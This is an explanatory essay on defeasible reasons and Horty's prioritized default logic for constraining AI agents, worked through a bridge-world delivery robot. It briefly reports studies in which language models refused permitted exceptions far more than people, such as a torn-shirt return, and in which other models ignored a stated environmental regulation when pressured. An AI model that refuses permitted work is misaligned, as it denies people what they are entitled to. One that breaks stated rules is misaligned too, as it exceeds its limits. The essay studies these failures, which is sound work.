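# Defeasible reasons as constraints on what an AI agent may do

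## What is a defeasible reason, and why give one to an AI agent?

A defeasible reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something, but that further facts can override or cancel. For example, a promise to meet a friend for dinner is usually reason enough to go, but not if a child is drowning in a pond on the way to the restaurant. Moral philosophers have written about such reasons since at least the 1930s, when W. D. Ross described features that make an act a duty so long as no other duty conflicts with it. Logicians later built formal systems for working out what follows from a set of such reasons. The philosopher John Horty developed one of these systems, a version of default logic, with reasons for action in mind.

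Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines behave towards people, have since begun to put such collections into artificial agents, which are robots or programs that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions. The agent still does its ordinary task, such as delivering packages, but its reasons limit what it may do while doing it.

### Reasons and verdicts

A *normative reason* is a fact that favours or disfavours an action, while a *motivating reason* is a consideration that moves someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce obesity among children, that fact is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is a motivating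 reason but doesn't count in favour of the tax. Someone can even have a motive where no normative reason exists, as when Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. Researchers who give an AI agent reasons want the normative kind.

A single normative reason often doesn't settle what to do. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, capture this by distinguishing *contributory* from *overall* assessments, using the example of the drowning child. The child's danger is a reason to save her, and the promise is a reason to go to dinner. Both are contributory because they count towards the overall verdict but don't determine it on their own. The overall verdict takes every relevant feature into account, and in this case saving the child is required and going to dinner is impermissible. Reasons can favour actions more or less strongly, but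 overall verdicts of this sort don't come in degrees, because an act is either permissible or not.

On a standard principle set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, an act is permissible if no alternative has weightier reasons behind it, and required if it is the only permissible act. Sometimes no act is required. For example, if a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason to keep quiet. If neither reason defeats the other, both telling it and keeping quiet are permissible. In a version of the rescue case with a burning building, the encyclopedia assigns 100 units of weight to saving the child and 25 to the promise, but only as an illustration, because philosophers dispute whether reasons have exact weights. An agent may be able to do without exact weights, since Horty's system uses a ranking instead, which can leave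 some pairs of reasons unranked.

Separating reasons from verdicts is useful in practice, as Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate with two questions. The first is why it was required to save the child, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would both answer that she was about to die. The second is why that fact is a reason. Answering this takes a moral theory, and the utilitarian will point to bad consequences while the Kantian will point to the child's dignity. An agent could therefore cite sensible reasons for its conduct without its designers having settled this dispute in ethics, although somebody still has to decide which facts to give the agent as reasons.

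### Overriding and cancelling

The child's danger *overrides* the promise, but an overridden reason remains a reason. As Knoks and Slavkovik observe, the promise still explains why you feel that you owe your friend an apology. And if the child climbs out of the pond unaided, the promise is again reason enough to go to dinner.

Suppose instead that the friend extracted the promise with threats. Many philosophers now hold that a coerced promise may give no reason to do anything. On this view, the coercion has *cancelled* the reason, or "disabled" it in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The coercion is not itself a reason for or against anything, and breaking the promise leaves nothing to apologise for.

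If an engineer confuses the two and encodes the coercion as a very strong reason against going to dinner, the agent will wrongly conclude that going is forbidden. Going to dinner is harmless, and the coercion only removes the promise as a reason to go, so you may still go if you want to. The agent therefore has to discard cancelled reasons before it weighs the rest, including those that turn out to be overridden.

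Background facts can also change a reason's strength while leaving it in force. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason to help them if you are the only person around, and a weaker one if the trouble is their own fault. Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon add *exclusionary* reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. If you promise your partner not to let your love of coffee affect how you spend a bonus, that love is still a reason to buy an espresso machine, but you may not act on it.

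### Why exceptionless rules fail

Defeasible reasons are useful because even good rules have exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) examine the rule against cutting in line. In one example, a customer at a deli who has already queued for soup sits down and drops the spoon on the floor. Going straight to the counter for another spoon or a glass of tap water is probably fine, but going there for a soda is not, even though the soda might hold up the queue no longer than the water.

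Requiring only people who intend to buy something to wait handles the spoon, the tap water and the soda, but it fails for someone who runs in to buy a bottle of water for a cyclist who has just fallen off a bike outside. People in most queues would presumably let that person through. If we add an exception for emergencies, somebody has to say how bad the fall must be, and whether the exception still applies when the next person in line has an emergency too.

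Language models can apply rules more strictly than people do. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and thirteen language models ten everyday policies, each with six degrees of violation, and asked for a yes or no. One policy allowed returns only of shirts in their original condition, and the customer's shirt had arrived torn. Of the people, 72.7% would have accepted the return, while the models mostly refused. When a friend had set a limit of $10 for flour and the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, and the models almost always declined. People also took the size of the violation into account. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, while 90.6% turned down one 15 miles outside. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all sixty combinations of policy and degree, and Google's Gemini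 models, the most flexible group, did so in forty-eight.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and what most people would do is not automatically what one ought to do. Still, it is hard to defend refusing the torn shirt. An agent needs the right exceptions rather than generally looser rules, because *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found the opposite failure in twelve language models, which often ignored a stated environmental regulation when a manager, a budget or a weak fine gave them an excuse.

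Some philosophers think a correct moral principle would include every exception. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, describes how people who believe that morality rests on general principles usually reply to cases like the coerced promise. They say the real reason was more complicated all along, and nobody had yet specified it in enough detail. This reply has two problems for someone building an agent.

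One is that the list does not end. DiSorbo and colleagues borrow this point from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible situation. Most real contracts do not, because drafting costs money and drafters cannot think of everything. Even twenty facts that may or may not hold allow more than a million combinations, and a table of verdicts would need a line for each.

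The other problem would remain even if someone finished the list of exceptions. If the rule "keep your promises unless A, or B, or C" is a strict logical statement, the agent must establish that A, B and C are all false before it can conclude that it should keep a promise. An agent that had promised to come to dinner would have to rule out every emergency and every threat before setting off. People just go to dinner unless something comes up, and the absence of an emergency is not part of their reason for going. Väyrynen reports an argument of this kind from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who distinguishes a reason from the conditions for its presence. The fact that something would be fun can be your whole reason for doing it, even though it would not be a reason if the fun consisted in something morally bad.

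### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

Going to dinner unless something comes up calls for a different notion of inference from the one in standard logic. Standard logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows whatever premises you add. In the textbook counterexample from everyday reasoning, you know that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, so you conclude that Tweety flies. Then you learn that Tweety is a penguin, and you withdraw the conclusion. You keep both premises, since Tweety is still a bird and it is still true that birds fly. Väyrynen stresses that you also don't have to admit that the original inference was unreasonable.

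An inference from a set of premises Γ to a conclusion φ is *nonmonotonic* if Γ supports φ but Γ together with some further premise ψ does not. In the Tweety example, Γ contains "Tweety is a bird" and "birds fly", φ is "Tweety flies", and ψ is "Tweety is a penguin", together with the background knowledge that penguins don't fly. Similarly, an agent may conclude from "I promised to come" that it ought to go. Once we add the premise that a child is drowning, that conclusion no longer follows, although the promise and the general connection between promising and doing both still stand.

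Väyrynen argues that "birds fly" does not mean "most birds fly", and that a default reason need not hold in most cases. How often promises are made under threat depends on how the world happens to be, and in a sufficiently nasty world nearly all of them might be. An uncoerced promise would still be just as much of a reason there. If this is right, an agent cannot learn what its reasons are just by counting how often a fact and an action go together.

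### States, actions, policies and rewards

Many agents in this line of work learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where everything is on a map. An *action* is something the agent can do next, and it leads to a new state, possibly depending on chance. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less than early ones.

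These definitions don't mention reasons. Some researchers try to express moral demands as additional rewards. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, keep moral demands separate from rewards. They label each state with facts that may be morally relevant, such as that a person is drowning, and these facts can serve as the agent's normative reasons.

### The bridge world

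To show what they want from such an agent, Baum and colleagues describe a small grid world. A narrow bridge connects solid ground in the north and south, and everything else is water. The agent, which you can picture as a delivery robot, starts on a random cell of the northern shore and has to bring a package to a random cell on the southern shore as fast as possible.

Other people wander the map aimlessly and can fall off the bridge. If the robot moves onto a bridge field where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the nearest water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless helped. The robot's *primitive actions* are moving one field north, east, south or west, staying idle, and pulling a person out of an adjacent water field. Reasons apply to broader *action types*, such as "rescue the person" or "wait in front of the bridge". A rescue may take several moves and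 then a pull.

Four situations can arise:

| Morally relevant facts | What seems to be expected of the robot |
| --- | --- |
| None | Deliver the package |
| A person is drowning | Interrupt the delivery and rescue them |
| A person is on the bridge, in the robot's way | Wait until they have crossed |
| A person is drowning, and another on the bridge blocks the way to them | Unclear |

A robot trained only for fast delivery would have no reason to stop in any of them. With the two reasons added, the middle rows look easy. The last row is hard because of where the people are. If the swimmer were within reach of the northern shore, the robot could pull them out while keeping off the bridge, and the two reasons would not compete. But the swimmer is beyond the bridge, so moving towards a rescue also brings the robot closer to pushing someone else in.

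Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma in the weak sense that two moral requirements conflict, and they leave open whether one of the options is right. They ask for a justifiable action, one that the normative reasons favour overall, rather than the right action. They also distinguish the reasons there are from the reasons the agent has. Ideally the two coincide, but a robot that had acquired the reason to wait and not yet the reason to rescue could act on every reason it had and still let someone drown.

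## How does default logic settle conflicts between reasons?

Default logic settles a conflict between reasons by looking for a set of rules that an agent could accept together without contradicting itself or ignoring a stronger rule that applies. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published the original version in 1980 to model reasoning from assumptions that have exceptions. Horty (2012) built on it in *Reasons as Defaults*, which ranks the rules and treats their premises as reasons.

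### Reiter's default rules

A rule in Reiter's logic has three parts, usually written A : C / B. A is the *prerequisite*, C the *justification* and B the *consequent*. According to *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), an agent that has established A may conclude B as long as C is consistent with its current beliefs. In the rule about birds, the prerequisite is that Tweety is a bird, and the justification and consequent are both that Tweety flies. The rule therefore applies unless the agent already has grounds to deny that Tweety flies. A rule whose justification and consequent are the same is called *normal*, and we can write it as X → Y. All of Horty's rules are normal.

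The order in which an agent applies such rules can matter, because the conclusion of one rule may block another. Reiter's definition of an extension therefore works by guessing and checking. Andersen and Rendsvig, in *Believing in Default Rules*, give a simplified version for normal rules. Guess a complete set of conclusions, E. Then build the smallest set that

- contains all the facts,
- contains everything that follows logically from its own members, and
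- contains Y whenever it contains X, the agent has the rule X → Y, and the guess E does not contain "not Y".

If the set you have built is E itself, then E is an extension.

Some collections of rules support more than one set of conclusions. The standard example is the Nixon Diamond. Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and one rule is that Quakers are pacifists, while another is that Republicans are not. If you assume that Nixon was a pacifist, that assumption blocks the Republican rule, and the Quaker rule then leads to the conclusion you assumed. The opposite assumption works just as well. Thomason points out in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book, that this conflicts with the usual idea of logical consequence, on which a theory has one set of conclusions. In Reiter's logic, a theory can have several sets, and occasionally it has none.

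If "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" are both default rules, Reiter's definition gives two extensions for Tweety the penguin, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety doesn't. Two extensions may be right for Nixon, but here we want the penguin rule to win because it is more specific, and that requires ranking the rules.

### Horty's definitions

In Horty's system, a default theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of a set of facts W, a set of default rules D, and a priority ordering < on those rules. The notation δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ has higher priority than rule δ. For a rule δ of the form X → Y, Prem(δ) is its premise X and Conc(δ) is its conclusion Y.

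The ordering of rules must be transitive, and no rule may outrank itself, but it need not rank every pair. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give two grounds for leaving some pairs unranked. Some reasons seem impossible to compare, as with Sartre's student, torn between fighting for the Free French and caring for his mother. Others are exactly equal, as when you have promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins. Andersen and Rendsvig object that a strict ordering cannot distinguish equal rules from incomparable ones, and they use a relation that can. The distinction does not affect the outcome under Horty's definitions, because only a strictly higher rule can defeat another.

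A *scenario* S is any subset of D. You can think of S as the rules the agent is considering accepting. Conc(S) is the set of their conclusions, and ⊢ means "logically entails". Horty defines three properties a rule can have relative to a scenario.

Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}

A rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S. The premises of triggered rules are the agent's reasons.

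Conflicted(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}

A rule is *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of S already commit the agent to the opposite of what the rule recommends.

Defeated(S) = {δ ∈ D : there is a δ′ ∈ Triggered(S) such that δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}

A rule is *defeated* if some triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.

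Binding(S) = the rules that are triggered, not conflicted and not defeated in S

The *binding* rules are the ones that supply good reasons from the standpoint of S. A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so that S = Binding(S). An agent that accepts a proper scenario has no ground for dropping any rule in it and no ground for adding another. The extension is everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of that scenario:

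E = Th(W ∪ Conc(S))

where Th stands for "all logical consequences of". *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) carries the same definitions over to a learning agent.

This test can let an agent believe A only because it believes A. Suppose W is empty and the only rule is A → A. If the agent accepts the rule, A follows and triggers the rule, and nothing conflicts with it or defeats it, so the scenario passes. Horty's appendix therefore adds a stricter test, which builds the scenario in stages, starting with no rules. At each stage, the agent adds the rules triggered by its conclusions so far, except any that are conflicted or defeated in the finished scenario. The rule A → A is never added, because nothing triggers it at the first stage.

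Horty also proves that the extensions are exactly Reiter's when the ranking is empty. With a ranking and finitely many rules, every extension is still one of Reiter's, so the ranking can only rule out some of Reiter's extensions.

### The four scenarios at the bridge

Baum and colleagues give their delivery robot two rules:

- δ₁: *bridge* → *wait* (if a person is on the bridge, wait in front of it)
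- δ₂: *drowning* → *rescue* (if a person is drowning, rescue them)

If only one of the two facts holds, it triggers only one rule, and the robot waits or rescues accordingly. If both facts hold but the swimmer is within reach of the northern shore, the only proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₂}, because the robot can obey both rules.

The conflict arises when the swimmer is beyond the bridge. The robot detects it by comparing the first steps each option allows. Rescuing can only begin with a move south onto the bridge, and waiting allows any action except that one. Since the two options share no first step, the robot adds the fact ¬(*wait* ∧ *rescue*), meaning that it cannot do both. The facts are now W = {*bridge*, *drowning*, ¬(*wait* ∧ *rescue*)}.

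Two rules have four subsets, and the robot tests each of them. W contains both premises, so both rules are triggered in every scenario.

| Scenario tested | Conflicted rules | Binding rules if δ₁ < δ₂ | Binding rules with no ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rule | None | δ₂ | δ₁ and δ₂ |
| δ₁ only | δ₂ | None | δ₁ (proper) |
| δ₂ only | δ₁ | δ₂ (proper) | δ₂ (proper) |
| Both rules | Both | None | None |

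Suppose first that rescue ranks higher. Rescuing rules out waiting, so δ₂ defeats δ₁ in every row. The empty scenario fails because it omits δ₂, which is binding. Accepting δ₁ alone fails because δ₁ is defeated. Accepting both fails because their conclusions contradict the fact that the robot cannot do both, and a contradiction entails everything, including the negation of each conclusion. Only {δ₂} contains exactly its own binding rules, so the robot ought to rescue the swimmer.

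Without a ranking, neither rule defeats the other. Each of the two single-rule scenarios leaves its own rule binding and makes the other rule conflicted, so both scenarios are proper, as in the Nixon Diamond. Baum and colleagues have the robot pick one of the two at random, but there are other ways to treat the choice.

The definition of defeat needs W because some conclusions conflict only given the background facts. *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a set of lecture slides by Horty, omits W and requires the stronger rule's conclusion to contradict the weaker one's by itself. That works for "flies" and "does not fly". But "rescue" contradicts "wait" only when the fact about the bridge is added, so under the shorter definition δ₂ would not defeat δ₁, and waiting would remain a proper scenario even with rescue ranked higher. A robot using that definition would therefore sometimes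 wait instead of rescuing people from drowning.

### Arguing about the ranking

So far the ranking has been fixed in advance, which may remove some of the flexibility that defeasible reasons were supposed to provide. The robot's conclusions are still defeasible, since learning that someone is drowning changes "wait" to "rescue". But no fact can change the ranking of rescue above waiting. The robot applies the same ranking even if the swimmer is wearing a life jacket and the person on the bridge is a toddler.

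Horty lets the agent reason about priorities in the same way as it reasons about everything else. Nair and Horty point out that people do this constantly. For example, you trust a meteorologist over a stranger about tomorrow's rain, and if somebody asks why, you give further reasons.

To make this possible, statements such as "δ₁ < δ₂" become sentences of the agent's own language, and default rules can have them as conclusions. W includes two axioms, that δ < δ′ rules out δ′ < δ and that priority is transitive. Each scenario S then has its own ranking, made up of the priority statements that follow from W and Conc(S). S is proper if it passes the usual test using that ranking. The ranking can help select the rules from which it follows without circularity, because the test only checks whether the ranking and the rules fit together.

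For example, suppose the coastguard's guidance says that rescue outranks waiting, while the delivery company's manual says the reverse. By law, the coastguard's guidance takes precedence over company manuals. Add three rules to δ₁ and δ₂, each with a premise that always holds:

- δ₃ concludes δ₁ < δ₂ (the coastguard's guidance)
- δ₄ concludes δ₂ < δ₁ (the manual)
- δ₅ concludes δ₄ < δ₃ (the law)

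The only proper scenario is {δ₂, δ₃, δ₅}. Nothing opposes δ₅, so the coastguard's guidance outranks the manual, and δ₃ defeats δ₄. Rescue therefore outranks waiting, and δ₂ defeats δ₁. The scenario that follows the manual, {δ₁, δ₄, δ₅}, is not proper because it contains δ₅, which makes δ₃ strong enough to defeat δ₄. In his slides, Horty uses rules of the same form to settle the Nixon Diamond in favour of pacifism.

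This resolves part of the worry. A further rule could reverse the ranking when the swimmer has a life jacket, but only if somebody has thought of it or the agent can learn it. The chain of reasons about reasons also has to stop somewhere, and in the example it stops at δ₅, which nobody had to defend.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

A ranking cannot express that one reason cancels another, as when threats cancel a promise. Horty handles this by adding a predicate, Out(δ), meaning that rule δ is out of consideration. A rule δ is *excluded* in S if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(δ). Horty also redefines triggering so that excluded rules cannot be triggered. Since only triggered rules can defeat others, an excluded rule has no influence.

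Exclusionary reasons, such as the promise about the espresso machine, take the same form. In an example Horty takes from Raz, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when deciding whether to send him to a private school. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine state education. The promise excludes the concern about state education, so the remaining reason, the good education, favours the private school.

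Suppose a lifeguard radios the robot at the bridge and tells it to leave the swimmer to her. We can write this as δ₃: *lifeguard* → Out(δ₂). The proper scenario is now {δ₁, δ₃}. The rescue rule is no longer triggered, so it cannot defeat the waiting rule, and the robot waits. If the robot then learns that the message was a hoax, a fourth rule can exclude δ₃, and the duty to rescue applies again.

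Excluding a reason need not exclude weaker ones. According to the slides, this is the problem with treating exclusion as just an extreme loss of weight, as several philosophers have, or as a priority below some threshold, as Horty once did. If a rule falls below the threshold, so does every rule ranked beneath it. Suppose a Captain orders a soldier to do something, a Major orders him not to, and a Colonel tells him to ignore the Major. The soldier should obey the Captain, because the Colonel has said nothing against the Captain's weaker order. Now suppose there are three mathematicians, in increasing order of reliability. The first claims to have proved a conjecture, the second claims to have disproved it, and the third says the second is too unreliable to trust. Here we should also disregard the first, who is even less reliable. Horty's definitions give the right result for the officers,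 and an extra axiom can be added for cases like the mathematicians'.

It is less clear whether a weak rule should be able to exclude a strong one. Horty's definitions allow this, because exclusion does not depend on rank. The epistemologist John Pollock thought it should not be possible. Horty disagrees, citing differences between legal standards of evidence. But he grants that we may want to prevent it in other settings, such as the military one. The robot's case is plainly another, since a passer-by who shouts "leave him!" should not be able to exclude the duty to rescue.

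Horty tentatively suggests writing the protection into the strong rule, so that δ₂ concludes both *rescue* and ¬Out(δ₂). The slides give the scenario containing only this rule as the proper one. By the definitions above, however, the scenario containing only the passer-by's rule is also proper. Accepting that rule excludes δ₂, and an excluded rule is not triggered, so its conclusion ¬Out(δ₂) has no effect. This can be fixed by putting the protection into a separate rule, *drowning* → ¬Out(δ₂), and ranking it above the passer-by's rule. The shout does not exclude this new rule, which therefore defeats the passer-by's rule and leaves the rescue rule in force.

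### Rules that defeat without being accepted

The definition of defeat is odd in that δ′ only has to be triggered to defeat δ. It doesn't have to be binding, or to belong to the scenario that the agent ends up accepting.

This causes a problem in the bridge world itself. Suppose someone is on the bridge and a swimmer is too far out for the robot to reach in time. No sequence of actions amounts to a rescue, so Baum and colleagues' construction adds the fact ¬*rescue* to W, which correctly makes the rescue rule conflicted. But *drowning* is still true, so the rule is still triggered, and it outranks the waiting rule. Its conclusion contradicts W, and a contradiction entails everything, including ¬*wait*. The rescue rule therefore defeats the waiting rule, even though the robot cannot carry out the rescue. No rule is binding, the proper scenario is empty, and the robot is free to deliver its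 package by pushing the person off the bridge.

The feature also causes problems when every action is possible. In the earlier example, the danger to a drowning child outranks your promise to have dinner with a friend. Suppose a paramedic already in the water orders you to stay out, and her order outranks your reason to attempt a rescue. You can obey her and still go to dinner, so presumably you should keep your promise. But under the definition, the child's danger still defeats the promise, even though the paramedic's order has defeated the child's danger. The only binding rule is the one to stay out of the water, so you have no obligation to go to dinner.

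According to a footnote by Andersen and Rendsvig, Horty's book calls this definition of defeat preliminary, though "adequate for a wide variety of ordinary examples", and replaces it in a later chapter. Under the new definition, a set of triggered rules D′ defeats δ if every rule in D′ outranks δ and the agent could substitute D′ for some lower-ranked rules in its scenario. The rest of the scenario, together with D′ and the facts, must be consistent and entail ¬Conc(δ).

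The consistency condition resolves both cases. An impossible rescue is inconsistent with the facts, so it cannot defeat anything, and the robot waits. The paramedic's order outranks the reason to rescue the child, so the order stays in the scenario. The reason to rescue is inconsistent with that order, so it cannot defeat anything either, and you go to dinner. Baum and colleagues use the preliminary definition, so their robot would need either the replacement definition or a simpler fix for the unreachable swimmer, which is to discard rules that no available action can satisfy before working out which rules defeat which.

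The revision does not help with another of Horty's examples, in which one rule requires you to switch on an alarm and a stronger rule requires the alarm to be off if it is on. Accepting only the weaker rule triggers the stronger one, which defeats it, but if you accept neither rule, nothing triggers the stronger one and the weaker one is binding. Accepting the stronger rule, with or without the weaker one, also fails, so there is no proper scenario and no extension. Horty lists three options: forbid such loops in the rules, generalise the definition with tools developed for paradoxes of truth, or accept that some sets of rules have no extension. Someone designing a robot can hardly choose the last, since the robot has to do something.

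Andersen and Rendsvig guarantee an extension differently, by ranking whole sets of rules instead of individual ones and choosing a highest-ranked set among those that meet certain consistency conditions. Such a set always exists if the number of rules is finite. Their system also lets untriggered rules count, which they regard as an advantage. In their example, you have a reason to attend a wedding if your aunt Petunia goes, because you like her company, and a different reason if she doesn't, because there would be no guests without you. You don't know whether she is going. In Horty's system, neither rule is triggered, so you have no reason to attend, although you would have one either way. In theirs, you conclude that you should go. The drawback is that an agent with the rule "if you strike a match, it lights" will also believe that a moist match would light, until it learns otherwise.

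### Chains of ranked rules

The alarm example depends on one rule's conclusion being another rule's premise. Such chains cause disagreement even when they don't loop. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three procedures on a case known as the Order Puzzle. The Captain orders Corporal O'Reilly to keep the heating on in winter, the Major orders him to keep the window shut in winter, and the Colonel orders him to keep the window open whenever the heating is on. The Colonel outranks the Major, who outranks the Captain, and it is winter.

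| Procedure | What O'Reilly should do | Order he breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy: keep applying the highest-ranked order that is applicable and consistent with the results so far | Heating on, window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction: guess the outcome, treat every order it activates as unconditional, and check that the ranking reproduces the guess | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
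| Optimization: choose the orders to obey by rank, as many as are jointly obeyable, then derive what follows | Window shut | The Captain's |

Horty's definitions agree with Reduction. Suppose O'Reilly accepts the Captain's and the Colonel's orders. The heating is on, so the Colonel's order is triggered and defeats the Major's. Both accepted orders are binding, and no other combination passes the test.

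The greedy result is hard to defend as a way of respecting rank, since O'Reilly breaks the highest-ranking officer's order to keep the other two. This happens because the Colonel's order does not apply until the heating is on, and by then O'Reilly has already shut the window on the Major's order. Horty's result is also questionable. O'Reilly could satisfy both senior officers by leaving the heating off, but he obeys the Captain, which makes the Colonel's order apply, and he then breaks the Major's. Hansen, in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, considers that earlier approaches do not resolve the puzzle satisfactorily. Liao and colleagues derive the Optimization procedure from Hansen's work, and it breaks only the lowest-ranking order. But it allows O'Reilly to disobey a superior just so that a further order never applies to him, and the Captain might reasonably object.

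The right answer probably depends on why the rules are ranked as they are, which the formalism doesn't record. Engineers face this choice in practice, because a ranking is easy to misread as an order of application. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* describes prioritised rules as applying in order from the highest rank, which produces the greedy answer rather than Horty's. The dispute doesn't arise for the bridge robot, because the premises of its rules are all facts about the situation and the conclusions are all types of action, so no rule can trigger another. It would arise for a robot with rules like "if you enter the building, sign in".

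### The cost of checking every subset

Baum and colleagues' robot finds its proper scenarios by testing every subset of its rules at each step. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ subsets, so ten rules have 1,024, twenty have about a million and forty have about a trillion. If the robot could test a million scenarios per second, twenty rules would take it about a second per step, thirty would take eighteen minutes and forty would take nearly thirteen days, which is too long to help a person who has fallen off the bridge. Under the construction's definition, working out which rules the robot cannot obey together also means going through subsets.

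This robot does not need the search. No rule can trigger another, so the robot can work out once which rules are triggered, discard those it cannot obey, and then work out which of the rest are defeated. This takes at most one comparison for each pair of rules, or 780 comparisons for forty rules. Rules count as compatible if at least one primitive action conforms with all of them, and the robot has only six primitive actions. It can therefore list the undefeated rules that each action satisfies and drop any list contained in another. The remaining lists are exactly the proper scenarios, so there are never more than six.

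This shortcut is unavailable when rules form chains, because the rules the agent accepts then affect which others are triggered. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) describes two other prioritised logics that avoid the guessing, one by Gerhard Brewka and the other by Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder. Both start from the facts and repeatedly apply the highest-ranked applicable rules. Brewka's version first extends an incomplete ranking to a complete one, so there is always a next rule to try. Building a single set of conclusions this way takes far fewer steps than testing every subset, but it is the greedy method from the Order Puzzle, which would have O'Reilly leave the window shut.

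## Which actions are permissible once the reasons are settled?

A proper scenario is a set of rules that the robot could accept together. If there is only one, its conclusions are the robot's obligations, and an action is permissible if it is compatible with all of them. But the unranked bridge dilemma has two proper scenarios with opposite conclusions, so the robot needs a way to get from two sets of conclusions to one verdict on what it may do.

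### Obligations from several extensions

Horty lists three options in his slides. An agent can pick one proper scenario arbitrarily, accept whatever at least one extension supports, or accept only what every extension supports. He calls the second option crazy as a policy for belief, since you would conclude both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't. It makes more sense for action, because people often think they have two obligations that they can't both meet.

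Horty develops two logics of obligation in his book, for two intuitions about moral conflicts. Write O(Y) for "the agent ought to do Y".

- On the *conflict account*, O(Y) holds if Y belongs to at least one extension.
- On the *disjunctive account*, O(Y) holds if Y belongs to every extension.

Baum and colleagues seem to state these definitions the other way round. But they adopt the disjunctive account for their robot and derive an overall obligation to do what one scenario requires or what another requires. That obligation fits the definitions given here.

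In the unranked dilemma, one extension contains *wait* and therefore also "not *rescue*", since the robot cannot do both. The other contains *rescue* and "not *wait*". If we call an action forbidden when the robot ought not to do it, the two accounts give these verdicts:

| Option | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Required and forbidden | Permissible but not required |
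| Rescue | Required and forbidden | Permissible but not required |
| Neither | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Taken literally, both definitions also imply that someone ought to be drowning, because every extension contains the facts. They should therefore apply only to statements about what the robot does.

The conflict account explains regret well. If you promised each of the identical twins that you would dine with them tonight, but can dine with only one, you will owe the other an apology. On the conflict account, you owe it because you had an obligation to each twin and broke one. On the disjunctive account, your only obligation was to dine with one twin or the other, and you met it. But a robot can't use the conflict account to decide what it may do, because on that account every option in a dilemma is forbidden.

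Nair and Horty show that conflicting obligations also cause trouble when an agent reasons from them using two principles that seem harmless. The first is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. The second is that if you ought to do each of two things, and they are consistent, you ought to do both. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. Meeting Sam entails meeting him or throwing him into a canal, so by the first principle you ought to do one or the other. That is consistent with not meeting him, so by the second principle you ought to do one or the other and not meet him. This entails throwing Sam into a canal, so by the first principle you ought to do that too.

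The conflict account blocks this argument because it only lets you combine obligations from the same extension. "Meet Sam or throw him into a canal" comes from one extension and "don't meet Sam" from the other. The problem would return if a programmer collected the obligations from all extensions into a single list and let the robot reason from it. At the bridge, the robot could conclude from "wait" and "don't wait" that it ought to push somebody into the water.

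The disjunctive account keeps both principles, but Horty doubts that we should always accept a conclusion just because every extension contains it. In his example, your elderly parents have half a million dollars each, and you should put down a deposit on a yacht only if you will inherit at least that much. Your brother says he will get your father's money and you will get your mother's. Your sister says she will get your mother's money and you will get your father's. Both are usually reliable. You inherit half a million in each extension, but the siblings contradict each other, and they might both be wrong.

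The obligation to wait or rescue has the same structure, since it rests on a different reason in each extension. I think it is safer than the conclusion in the yacht example, though, because the two reasons don't discredit each other. There is someone on the bridge and someone else in the water, and only a ranking of the two reasons is missing.

### Permission without a prohibition, and permission from a norm

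So far an action has counted as permissible if the robot has no obligation to refrain from it. Philosophers call this *weak* permission. With P(Y) for "Y is permissible":

P(Y) holds if and only if O(¬Y) does not.

*Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning* (Dong 2017) states that standard deontic logic defines permission this way and requires that whatever is obligatory is also permissible. The disjunctive account meets this requirement as long as there is at least one extension and the extensions are consistent. The conflict account violates it because it makes waiting both required and forbidden.

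If there is no extension, as with the rules about switching an alarm on and off, the two accounts fail in opposite ways. On the conflict account, the robot has no obligations because there is no extension to contain them, so it may do anything. On the disjunctive account, every statement trivially belongs to all of the extensions, so every action is both required and forbidden. A robot using either account needs a fallback for this case.

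Weak permission depends on which reasons the robot has. A robot that has not yet acquired the rule about people on the bridge has weak permission to push them off, but only because the missing rule leaves it with no obligation not to.

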